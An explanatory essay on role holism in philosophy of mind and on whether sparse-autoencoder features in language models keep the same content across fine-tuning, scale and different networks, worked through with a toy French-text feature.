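# Role holism and whether a neural network feature keeps its content across fine-tuning, scale and different models

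## What a feature is, and what it means for content to depend on causal role

A feature is a pattern of activation inside a neural network that researchers treat as standing for something, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often report that a feature of one network is also present in a retrained version of it, in a larger network or in another developer's network. Role holism is the philosophical view that what a feature stands for, its content, depends on its total causal role, which consists of everything that activates it and everything it changes later in the network and in the output. If this view is right, a change almost anywhere in the network around a feature casts doubt on the claim that its content has stayed the same.

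### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output are its activations. The numbers that training has set, and that stay fixed while the model runs, are its weights. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

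$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term moves information between token positions. The MLP term transforms each position separately, starting from h′, the stream with the attention term added. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added.

A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a pattern across those numbers is a direction in that space. The dot product of a direction and an activation vector, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results, measures how strongly the direction is present in the vector. Much interpretability work assumes that an activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength that varies with the input. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with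 known exceptions, since some content seems to be represented in curved or multidimensional structures.

Single neurons would be simpler to study than directions, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three feature directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zeros gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same rule gives those two features half their true strength. This packing therefore works best when few features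 are active at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed responses can also arise without it.

### How a sparse autoencoder yields latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to take such mixtures apart. It rebuilds another network's activations from a few active items out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder and a decoder do the work:

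$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector at one place in the model, and *f* is a much longer list of numbers, one for each item in the dictionary. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its entry in *f*, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices to make the following quantity small on average:

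$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the size of the entries in *f*, so that most are zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers usually fix the decoder directions at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of *f* and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making *f* any sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries.

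Each item in the dictionary is called a latent. It has an encoder part, which determines when it is active, and a decoder part, which is the direction it contributes. Training does not label the latents, so researchers, or a language model working for them, read the passages on which a latent is most active and propose a description. The experimenter chooses how many latents the dictionary has. Published studies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, have used dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 latents. With a different dictionary, one latent may split into several narrower ones. A latent is therefore a candidate feature, and further tests have to show whether the model uses it.

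Such tests exist for French. Deng and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each latent by its mean activation on one language minus its mean activation on the other nine. In most of the languages they report on, one latent scored well above the rest. These latents responded to context as well as vocabulary. Putting a Spanish phrase before a French noun lowered the French latent's activity on that noun and raised the Spanish latent's. The team then removed the directions of a language's top two latents from the residual stream by subtracting each activation vector's projection onto them. The model's prediction error rose far more on text in that language than on text in others. *LangFIR* (2026) found the same selective damage in Llama 3.1 8B with features for Polish, Chinese, Portuguese and German. The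 labels are imprecise, though, since in six layers of Gemma 2 2B the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for several things inside a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and nodes in a circuit (a part of the network's computation that explains some behaviour). Researchers also use the word for things outside the model. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses in one influential 2020 paper, which describes features in the network that are connected by weights, but also counts heads, which are parts of actual dogs, among "dog related features".

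Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends these terms to the field. On a street map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the layout of the streets. For a French-text feature, the vehicle is a direction in the activations of some layer, and the content is, on the usual reading, *this text is French*. Most SAE research uses "feature" to mean the vehicle. Finding the same vehicle in two networks is a different result from finding the same content in them.

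There is an old dispute about what gives a vehicle its content. For a neural network, Williams and colleagues list the main candidates as the vehicle's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a feature similarly, requiring that activity in it predict the presence of a concept and also matter causally to it. Both proposals require some incoming connection and some outgoing connection. Holists and their critics disagree about how much the details of the outgoing connections contribute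 to *which* content a feature has, and neither proposal settles this.

### The parts of a causal role

A feature's causal role has an input side and an output side. The input side is whatever makes the feature active, such as particular words, the surrounding context, or earlier features that feed into it. The output side is whatever the feature changes when it is active, both in later layers and in the text the model produces. The feature's place among other features spans both sides, with links from earlier features on the input side and to later features on the output side.

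The division is easy to see in an SAE. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as an encoder part that reads from the residual stream and a decoder part that writes into it. They compare the encoder part with the model's vector for every input token to find which tokens would switch the latent on, and they compare the decoder part with the vectors that score possible next tokens to find which ones the latent promotes. They also calculate how the latent's contribution changes what the next layer attends to. A latent can affect attention considerably even when neither part aligns with a recognisable word.

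These predictions come from the weights. Liu and Deng tested the output-side predictions by setting a latent's activation to zero while the model ran. From each layer, they sampled 100 latents whose decoder parts pointed to a coherent group of words. Zeroing one of these latents shifted the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparison latents active at the same position, the median was 0.02 to 0.13.

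The text that activates a feature can differ from the text the feature promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and gave each an input score and an output score. Both scores are based on the words that the latent's decoder direction favours. A high input score means that the latent becomes active on those words, and a high output score means that boosting the latent makes the model more likely to produce them. Latents rarely scored high on both. A layer-8 latent tied to the word "primary" scored 0.82 on input and almost nothing on output. Steering with it, which means boosting it to see how the model's behaviour changes, did not make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model repeated the word "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer-22 latent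 for "hair" scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Something in the text must still activate the hair latent, but its input score of 0 means that the words that activate it are not the words it promotes, so a description based on one side could mislead about the other.

Even a single latent's effect on the output is hard to state as one fact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed each time. Few latents changed the scores in the same direction every time. Latents involved in recalling facts about cities tended to have effects confined to a handful of directions. The effects were scattered for latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the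 prompt, which makes sense if the latent supports the copying and the prompt supplies the word. We can describe what such a latent does only by saying which words' scores it would raise in each context.

### Conceptual roles and role holism

Conceptual-role semantics explains meaning in terms of conditional facts of this kind. It is a family of theories on which the meaning of a word, or the content of a thought, consists in how a speaker or thinker uses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of the concept *vixen*, which a person has if they are ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, adds that a thought's role includes what it would have caused in other circumstances, as well as what it does cause.

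The definition that matters most for neural networks comes from Block's (1986) *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*: "Conceptual role is total causal role, abstractly described." Block illustrated the abstraction with herring. Their total causal role includes their effects on what they eat and what eats them, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that have to do with human dining. In the same way, a symbol's conceptual role includes only the causal links that mediate reasoning, decision-making and the like. On this account, a symbol in the head means "if … then" by having the right effects in combination with other symbols. For example, when the symbol is placed between "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is an animal", adding "Felix is a cat" tends to make the system produce "Felix is an animal", while adding "Felix is not an animal" instead tends to make it produce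 "Felix is not a cat".

Some philosophers hold that a symbol's causal role ends at the boundary of the body. Others extend it to the things in the world that a person sees and handles. Block takes the first view and treats the role as only one of two components of meaning. The other component ties the symbol to what it refers to.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that conceptual role theory can apply to language models, and that meaning has to be sought in how a model's internal states relate to each other, since neither the architecture nor the training data will reveal it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more cautious, because conceptual roles in the traditional sense involve inference and the way concepts combine, and it is debatable whether similarities among vectors amount to that. The same doubt applies to the causal links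 between features. Treating one feature driving another as the counterpart of one thought leading to another is an assumption, though a natural one for a system whose whole computation consists of such links.

Suppose we grant it. The next thing to decide is how much of the role fixes content, and there are three standard positions:

- **Role holism:** a feature's content depends on its total causal role, with no part of the role left out in principle.
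- **Molecularism:** only some of the links in the role fix content, and the others can change without changing it.
- **Atomism:** content does not depend on links to other representations at all, but on something else, such as a causal link to the thing represented.

Block points out that conceptual-role semantics does not force a choice between holism and molecularism, because its defenders can count only part of a concept's role as fixing its content. But molecularists need a principle for choosing that part. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, and a second pair of people differ in the same way over "animal". A molecularist who wants to call the first case a difference of opinion about tigers and the second a difference in what "tiger" means has to explain why the line falls there.

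### A toy feature before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It adjusts the existing weights, so the network normally keeps its layers and dimensions, but its computation may change.

Imagine a language model with a French-text feature that drives three later features, A, B and C. The weight on each link tells how strongly the later feature responds. Developers then fine-tune the model, with this result:

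| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate the feature | French text | the same French text |
| Weight to later feature A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight to later feature B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight to later feature C | 0.0 | 0.6 |

When a French sentence activated the feature at strength 2, the feature used to push A, B and C by 1.6, 1.0 and 0. Now it pushes them by 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2. Its input links and its link to A are unchanged, but its link to B has nearly disappeared and it has a new link to C. Does the feature still have the same content?

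There are intuitions on both sides. Yetman describes a person who reliably gets lost because they hold their map of Toronto the wrong way round, but it is still a map of Toronto. By analogy, the fine-tuned model has the same French-text feature and uses it differently. On the other side, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the example of a thermostat against purely causal theories of content. Something that merely responds to red things does not have the concept *red*, because having the concept also involves knowing that red things are coloured and not blue. If a state's identity depends partly on what follows from it, a large change in what follows matters to whether it is still the same state.

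Researchers who say that a feature "is still there" after fine-tuning may be answering any of three different questions.

*Is it the same direction?* This question is about the vehicle, and in principle we can answer it by measuring whether the direction has changed. A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once, gives each latent one direction per model so that the two can be compared.

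*Does it have the same role?* The answer to the first question does not settle this one. In the simplest picture, each later feature has a reading direction, and the weight on a link is the dot product of that reading direction with the French-text direction. Fine-tuning could leave the French-text direction unchanged and turn only the reading directions of B and C, which would change the weights in the table. Conversely, applying the same rotation to every direction in the residual stream, and to the weights that read from it and write to it, leaves every dot product unchanged. Each feature then has a new direction but the same role. As Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream singles out one set of axes, so the rotated network computes the same thing.

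Measurement can't settle whether the toy feature has the same content without a theory of what fixes content. An atomist who ties content to what activates the feature will say it does. For a molecularist, the answer depends on whether the links to B and C are among those that count. A role holist has to say it doesn't, even if the weight to B had only fallen from 0.5 to 0.49. This is the starting point of the instability argument, the argument that under holism any change in a system changes the content of everything in it.

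## The argument that no two networks share content, and the replies to it

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore gave the instability argument its best-known form, as an objection to the theory that a word's meaning is its role in inference. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, describe a slippery slope that starts from this theory and ends with no two people ever sharing a belief. If causal links between features take the place of inferences between sentences, the argument runs as follows:

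1. A feature's content depends at least partly on its links to other features.
2. No principled distinction separates the links that fix content from the links that do not.
3. So all of a feature's links fix its content, which is role holism.
4. Any difference in what fixes a feature's content makes a difference to that content.
5. No feature has exactly the same total role as a feature in another network, or in the same network after further training.
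6. So no feature has the same content as a feature in another network, or in the same network after further training.

*Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block 1993) describes two people, only one of whom infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake". If every inference affects what words mean, the two mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". They seem to disagree about whether rattling snakes are dangerous, but the claim one accepts is not the claim the other rejects. The difference then spreads to other words through their inferential links. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Meaning Holism* (Jackman 2014, revised October 2026), "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a change at one end of the chain reaches the other.

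The encyclopedia lists what would be lost if no two people shared content. Nobody could change their mind about a claim, because rejecting it would alter what its words mean. People could communicate only if they already agreed on everything, which would leave them nothing to tell each other. Psychology would lose generalisations such as the expectation that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will reach for it, because these presuppose that many people can have the same belief. The comparable loss for networks would be any finding about one feature in several models. "Removing the French-text feature harms predictions on French text" would be true of only one network at one stage of its training, and a study of another network, or of the same network after more training, could not test the same feature.

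Fodor and Lepore take these results as a reason to give up role theories of meaning. They also concede that the move from steps 1 and 2 to step 3 is a slippery-slope argument, and that such arguments often lead from true premises to false conclusions. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, compares the move to an argument about baldness. No principled number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Step 3 likewise does not follow from steps 1 and 2.

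Step 4 is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holism about what *fixes* meaning does not by itself make meaning unstable. Instability also requires step 4, the claim that the function from roles to contents is one-to-one, so that a different role always yields a different content. This is trivially true if content *is* total role, but if content only depends on total role, two roles might yield the same content. A holist who rejects step 4 therefore doesn't have to say that the French-text feature loses its content when one weight falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

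The toy feature from the previous section can serve as a test for the replies. Before fine-tuning, its weights to the later features A, B and C were 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Afterwards they were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, and the same French text still activated it.

### Counting only some of the links

Molecularists reject step 2. If only the link to A fixes content, the toy feature keeps its content. But if only the link to B does, the feature's content has changed, so the molecularist needs a reason to choose A over B.

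The traditional reason would be that some inferences are analytic: they hold purely because of what the words mean, as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to. W. V. Quine attacked this idea in 1951, and many philosophers concluded that there is no principled line between analytic claims and claims that depend on how the world is. Drawing that line is at least as hard in a network. We can read from the weights that the link to A is stronger than the link to B, but nothing marks one link as part of a definition and the other as information about French.

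In *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, Boghossian (1993) replies that the links that fix meaning need not be analytic. A theory may hold that nobody means *dog* by "dog" unless they are ready to infer "animal" from it, without holding that the inference is valid, let alone valid because of meaning alone. In the same way, the link to A could help make the toy feature a French-text feature even if A sometimes leads the model to a wrong prediction.

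Boghossian also denies that Quine showed there are no analytic inferences. Anyone who thinks that words have determinate meanings has to allow that two words could mean the same, and swapping one for the other would then be valid by meaning alone. If Quine's thesis is instead that no inference ever fixes meaning, it contradicts role theories but is not an argument against them. These points show that molecularism is possible. They leave open which inferences fix a word's meaning, and Boghossian admits that nobody has come close to specifying them.

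Michael Devitt's *A Case for Semantic Localism*, a 1996 book chapter, defends molecularism against the charge that it has no principled basis. According to Yen's *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* (2017), Devitt's criterion is that a link fixes meaning only if it helps determine what the word refers to. He reasons that we ascribe meanings to explain behaviour and to use other people's words and thoughts as guides to the world. By this test the toy feature probably keeps its content. If it refers to French text because French text activates it, A, B and C don't help determine its reference, since they are effects of the feature. The result might be different for a feature deep in a network, because links from earlier features could help determine what it refers to.

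Yen accepts that this criterion is principled but argues that it gives no reason to prefer molecularism to holism. One of Devitt's arguments for it assumes that meaning consists entirely of properties that determine reference and truth, which a holist need not grant. Yen also finds a mistake in a common argument for molecularism. If someone stops inferring "frustrated" from "bachelor", the meaning of "bachelor" seems not to change, and molecularists conclude that the inference never helped to determine it. The same reasoning fails for force, which equals mass times acceleration by Newton's second law. Halving the mass and doubling the acceleration leaves the force unchanged, but force still depends on both. So even if we feel sure that the toy feature survives when its link to B weakens, we can't conclude that this link contributed nothing.

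The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami argues that the links that determine content vary with the situation. In the encyclopedia's example, two people with very different beliefs about sugar can still mean the same thing when one offers it with coffee, because only its taste and appearance matter then. Likewise, the toy feature would have the same local content before and after fine-tuning on any passage where B and C don't affect the output. But people usually ask whether a feature has kept its content because they want to know about the passages where the two versions might behave differently, and B and C do affect the output on those passages. The encyclopedia raises a similar worry that two people who disagree about sugar may not share a local content, because the belief they disagree about is relevant to the conversation.

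### Tying content to the inputs

Atomists reject step 1. They hold that the toy feature keeps its content because its inputs are the same. This view fits the usual way of labelling latents.

Fodor and Lepore favour atomism partly because of an argument about phrases. The meaning of "brown cow" has to follow from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", or we could not understand new phrases. But a person can infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from either word alone, so total inferential role does not combine the way meaning does. Block replies that a holist can include "dangerous if it is a cow" in the role of "brown", so that the phrase's role does follow from the roles of its parts. Leaving that inference out would assume that holism is false. So the argument does not settle the matter in favour of atomism.

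Atomism also has trouble with error. Suppose that Haitian Creole sometimes activates the French-text feature. We would like to call this a mistake, but if the feature stands for whatever activates it, it stands for French or Creole, and the activation is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Atomists have tried to solve it by counting only what activates a representation under ideal conditions, or only what activated it while the thinker was learning. Fodor's solution is that the mistaken activations depend on the correct ones, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on any of these solutions, even among atomists. The appeal to learning is awkward for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning is more learning. If a feature's content is fixed by the text that activated it during training, new training text could change that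 content even when the feature's response to French stays the same.

Simple atomism faces a further problem, which goes back to Gottlob Frege. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning. Similarly, two features could be active on exactly the same passages, with one leading the model to predict French words and the other leading it to predict a translation into English. Simple atomism would give both features the same content. It also works better for "cat" than for "of" or "unless", which do not pick out a kind of thing that could cause their use. Latents that help a model copy an earlier word raise a similar difficulty, since no particular subject matter activates them.

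Fodor and Lepore admit that their alternative is austere. If meaning is only a relation between words and the world, there are no semantic relations between words for linguists to study. A language could also contain a word meaning *dog* and no other words. The network equivalent is a model whose only feature stands for French text and has no downstream effects. Many people will doubt that such a feature stands for anything.

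Two-factor theories are meant to keep the advantages of both sides. Block's theory counts reference as wide content and internal role as narrow content. After fine-tuning, the toy feature's wide content is still French text, but its narrow content has changed. In the version Block describes, wide content matters most for translation and communication, and narrow content matters most for explaining behaviour. The wide content that the feature keeps is therefore less useful than its narrow content for predicting what the fine-tuned model will do.

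Narrow content may also be very unstable. Block describes twins who grow up in separate communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whiskey. At ten, the twins are still alike on the inside, so their narrow contents match. By twelve, each has learned the ordinary facts about grug, including its English translation, and their narrow contents differ. Learning these facts must have changed the narrow content of at least one twin. If this is right, even light fine-tuning could change a feature's narrow content.

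Fodor and Lepore also ask what keeps the two factors, inferential role and reference, matched. If they are independent, something could have the inferential role of "water" but refer to the number four. A feature could have all the effects of a French-text feature but refer to the weather. Two-factor theorists need to explain why such mismatches are impossible, or why they do not matter.

### Similar content in place of the same content

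Gilbert Harman and Block proposed that holists ask how similar two contents are instead of whether they are the same. Block defends this by comparison with belief. A person can be nearly certain of each of a hundred claims and still doubt that all hundred are true. This looks like a contradiction if the person can only believe or not believe a claim, but not if belief comes in degrees. Degrees of similarity might resolve the difficulty about meaning in the same way.

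For the toy feature we can calculate a number. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. For the two sets of output weights,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.5^2 + 0^2}\;\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.6^2}} = \frac{0.69}{0.943 \times 1.005} \approx 0.73$$

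So the output side of the role is fairly similar before and after. The result depends heavily on which links we put in the lists. Suppose that the feature also has one input link, with an unchanged weight of 1:

| Links compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| B and C | 0.16 |
| A, B and C | 0.73 |
| The input link, A, B and C | 0.87 |

The feature is the same in every row. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland's geometric account of concepts, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue that measuring similarity requires choosing dimensions and giving each a weight. Deciding which dimensions matter to a concept, they argue, is the old problem of deciding which inferences matter to it. Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity of meaning are or how they relate to one another.

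Their example is the concept of Nebraska. You believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, so the distance between our concepts is undefined until someone decides how to treat the missing dimension. The toy calculation involves a similar unstated decision, because it gives the link to C a weight of 0 before fine-tuning. That makes sense if C already existed and the French-text feature did not drive it. If fine-tuning created C, the link had no earlier weight, and using 0 is a choice about how to treat a missing dimension.

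A more serious difficulty for holists is that the calculation multiplies the old weight to A by the new weight to A, which assumes that A is the same feature in both versions. A strict holist denies that any feature is the same in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same circularity in the meanings of ordinary words. I might say that my wife and I mean similar things by "cat" because we both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, but this assumes that we mean the same by "mammal" and "pet". If a researcher instead identified A by its direction or by what activates it, the answer would be definite, but the similarity of roles would then depend on a sameness that has nothing to do with total role.

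Even a good measure of similarity might not do the work of identity. Fodor and Lepore consider four jobs that we want a theory of meaning to do:

- **Truth conditions.** "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it does not make the sentence true. Talk of rough truth is no help, since dogs are similar to cats and it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats.
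- **Compositionality.** If "brown" has a certain meaning, that meaning is part of what "brown dog" means. Similarity does not carry over so reliably. "Cat" resembles part of "The leopard is on the mat", because both are about felines. Part of that sentence resembles part of "The explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. "Cat" resembles nothing in the sentence about the explosion.
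- **Translation.** Similarity looks most at home here, since good translations are often inexact. But a finite set of rules has to translate infinitely many sentences, and it can do so only by building each translation up from its parts. The previous difficulty therefore returns.
- **Explanation.** Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in an imitation designed to look like one. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very like a landscape without one, and much of the purpose of cognition is to tell them apart.

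Fodor and Lepore trace all this to a difference between identity and similarity. Two things can be identical without qualification, but they are similar only in some respect, and it can matter which. Suppose that C makes the toy model answer in French, and that French input activates C through this feature only after fine-tuning. The figure of 0.73 doesn't distinguish this change from one of the same size at a harmless feature. The case about explanation seems to me the strongest of the four for neural networks. The point about truth conditions has less force, since many features don't obviously have them.

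Researchers could try to recover a yes-or-no answer by setting a threshold, so that two features count as the same if their similarity is at least, say, 0.8. The resulting relation is not transitive. For example, suppose similarity is measured by cosine and three features have directions in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.87, so the first feature matches the second and the second matches the third. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the first does not match the third. But if the first feature has the same content as the second, and the second has the same content as the third, the first must have the same content as the third, so passing the threshold can't amount to having the same content.

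Small changes can add up across a series of models. Suppose a feature turns by 30 degrees in each of six rounds of fine-tuning, always in the same plane and the same direction. Every version passes the similarity test against the one before it, but the last points in the opposite direction from the original. A higher threshold would still allow the same drift over more, smaller steps. Comparing every version with the original avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which version we choose as the reference.

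Holists have several answers. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, accepts that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it avoids them in practice. For the tiger, this could mean using a measure that gives enough weight to danger to separate the two landscapes. Block answers that psychological laws can generalise over contents without naming any, as in "If someone wants a goal and believes that an action is necessary for it, they will try to do it". Such a law can hold for everyone even if no two people ever have exactly the same goal. A similar generalisation for networks is "Boosting a feature boosts the later features that it drives". It requires no shared content, but it doesn't tell us what boosting the French-text feature will do in an untested model.

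The circularity problem about "mammal" and "pet" has a different answer. A two-factor theorist can first match beliefs by their wide content and then count how many two people share. In the toy case, this means matching A, B and C across the two versions by what they refer to and then comparing the weights. The cosine of 0.73 then measures how similar the roles of the matched features are, so the account still needs identity of reference as well as similarity of role.

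### Content that depends on every link and survives some changes

The remaining reply rejects step 4. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, points out that a student's final grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but a slightly worse quiz result need not change it. The function from marks to grades is many-to-one, so two students can earn the same grade with quite different marks. If the function from roles to contents is also many-to-one, a holist can say that every link contributes to content but that content survives many changes. Jackman calls this moderate holism, and notes that both defenders and critics of holism had mostly assumed that holists were committed to instability.

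A simple rule shows how this could work for the toy feature. Let its content go with whichever later feature it drives most strongly:

$$\text{content} = \arg\max\,(w_A,\, w_B,\, w_C)$$

The largest weight is 0.8, to A, both before and after fine-tuning, so the content has not changed. This rule is not a form of molecularism, because it uses all three weights. If the weight to B had risen to 0.9, the content would have changed under this rule, but not for a molecularist who counts only the link to A. The actual changes at B and C were too small to alter the result.

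The rule shows that content can depend on a feature's whole role and still be stable, but it is a poor theory of content. Every feature whose strongest effect is on A gets the same content, whatever activates it. The weight to C can also rise from 0 to 0.79 without changing the content, and then a further rise of 0.02 changes it completely.

David Lewis proposed a less arbitrary rule. In Block's account of it, a state can satisfy a definition by fitting most of it. If three inferences are closely tied to the meaning of "if", then a word means *if* when it supports at least two of them. Suppose that a French-text feature is defined by driving A, B and C, and that a link counts when its weight is at least 0.3. The toy feature drives A and B before fine-tuning and A and C afterwards, so it qualifies both times. Block notes that more than one thing may now fit the definition. For example, a different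 feature that drove only B and C would also qualify.

Jackman's own function comes from the principle of charity, which N. L. Wilson put forward in 1959. Under this principle, a speaker's words refer to whatever makes the most of the speaker's beliefs true, with deeply held beliefs counting for more than peripheral ones. If Peter thinks that elephants are afraid of mice and Mary does not, the same animals still make most of each person's beliefs about elephants true, so both refer to elephants and they really disagree. Changing one belief rarely changes what a word refers to, but changing enough of them could. Jackman's *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* describes this view as combining an atomistic account of what words mean with a holistic account of why they mean it.

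Jackman can also use this to answer the question about water and the number four. The beliefs that make up a person's conception of water also determine what "water" refers to, so the two factors can't vary independently.

Moderate holism works best when content includes something outside the system. Jackman observes that meaning tends to be unstable if it is internal, because the simplest internal theory identifies a word's meaning with the beliefs and inferences associated with it, so any change in those changes the meaning. Interpretability researchers who want to use his reply would need a counterpart of the principle of charity for networks. They might, for instance, interpret all of a model's features together, so that what the features stand for is true of the text as often as possible. French text would very likely remain the best interpretation of the toy feature, since its inputs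 are unchanged. But features are not beliefs, and researchers would have to explain what it means for a copying latent to be true of anything.

*Holistic Theories of Content and Instability* (2014) accepts that holists have won the argument in principle. It objects that the properties of the function from roles to contents don't show us how to build a stable theory, and it recommends starting from the explanatory work that representations do in cognitive science. The toy case supports this. We could invent one many-to-one rule on which the feature keeps its content and another on which it loses it, and nothing in the weights would settle which to use. If we use the feature to explain how the model recognises French, its content has survived, but if we use it to explain what the model does next, the new link to C may be too important to ignore.

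### Grindrod's holism about language models

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that the features found by sparse autoencoders do not count against holism. They might seem to, because if a language model builds the meaning of "king" out of features for *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*, then meaning has basic parts, and words do not get their meanings from one another. The paper is about word meaning and does not ask whether a feature in one model is identical to a feature in another. Its holism also differs from role holism, which concerns causal links. Extending earlier work with Porter and Hansen, Grindrod takes a word's meaning in a language model to consist in how near it lies to other words in the model's space.

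Latents add up to an activation vector, but that does not make them parts of a meaning. Grindrod's analogy is to print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Some columns would recur, and one could reassemble many words from them, but one would learn nothing about what the words mean by studying the columns.

The latents do not look like basic meanings either. Only four latents in an early sparse autoencoder were noticeably active on the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. The one for forms of "grow" was at about 45% of its maximum. The other three, at 8 to 15%, were for "-ing" endings, first-person text and verbs about the body. Nearly all of the word's meaning is in one latent, so the autoencoder hardly broke it into parts. A random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B included ones for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and video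 compression standards.

Latents in larger dictionaries correspond less closely to basic meanings. A small dictionary might have latents for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A larger one can have a separate latent for each of the six combinations, such as *blue square*, so that fewer latents are active at once. For the same reason, a latent for women's names can become a latent for women's names other than Lily, if Lily has its own latent.

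This is good evidence against treating latents as the atoms of word meaning, but weaker evidence for holism. Grindrod notes that a flat dictionary of separately labelled latents looks more like atomism. The case for holism is that features, like words, lie near others with similar meanings, so they can join the words in one network of similarities. But an atomist would expect the same arrangement. If each latent got its content independently from the text that activates it, latents with similar triggers could still end up close together, and the distances between them would not determine their content.

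Grindrod sees one obstacle to adding features to the network. Features are directions in a continuous space, so a third direction lies between any two of them. If every such direction is a feature, there are infinitely many features, and it is hard to see how they could form a network of nodes. Grindrod answers that most intermediate directions mean nothing. We should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*, or between the neighbouring features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. The space of meanings is therefore at least partly discrete, and the features are countable.

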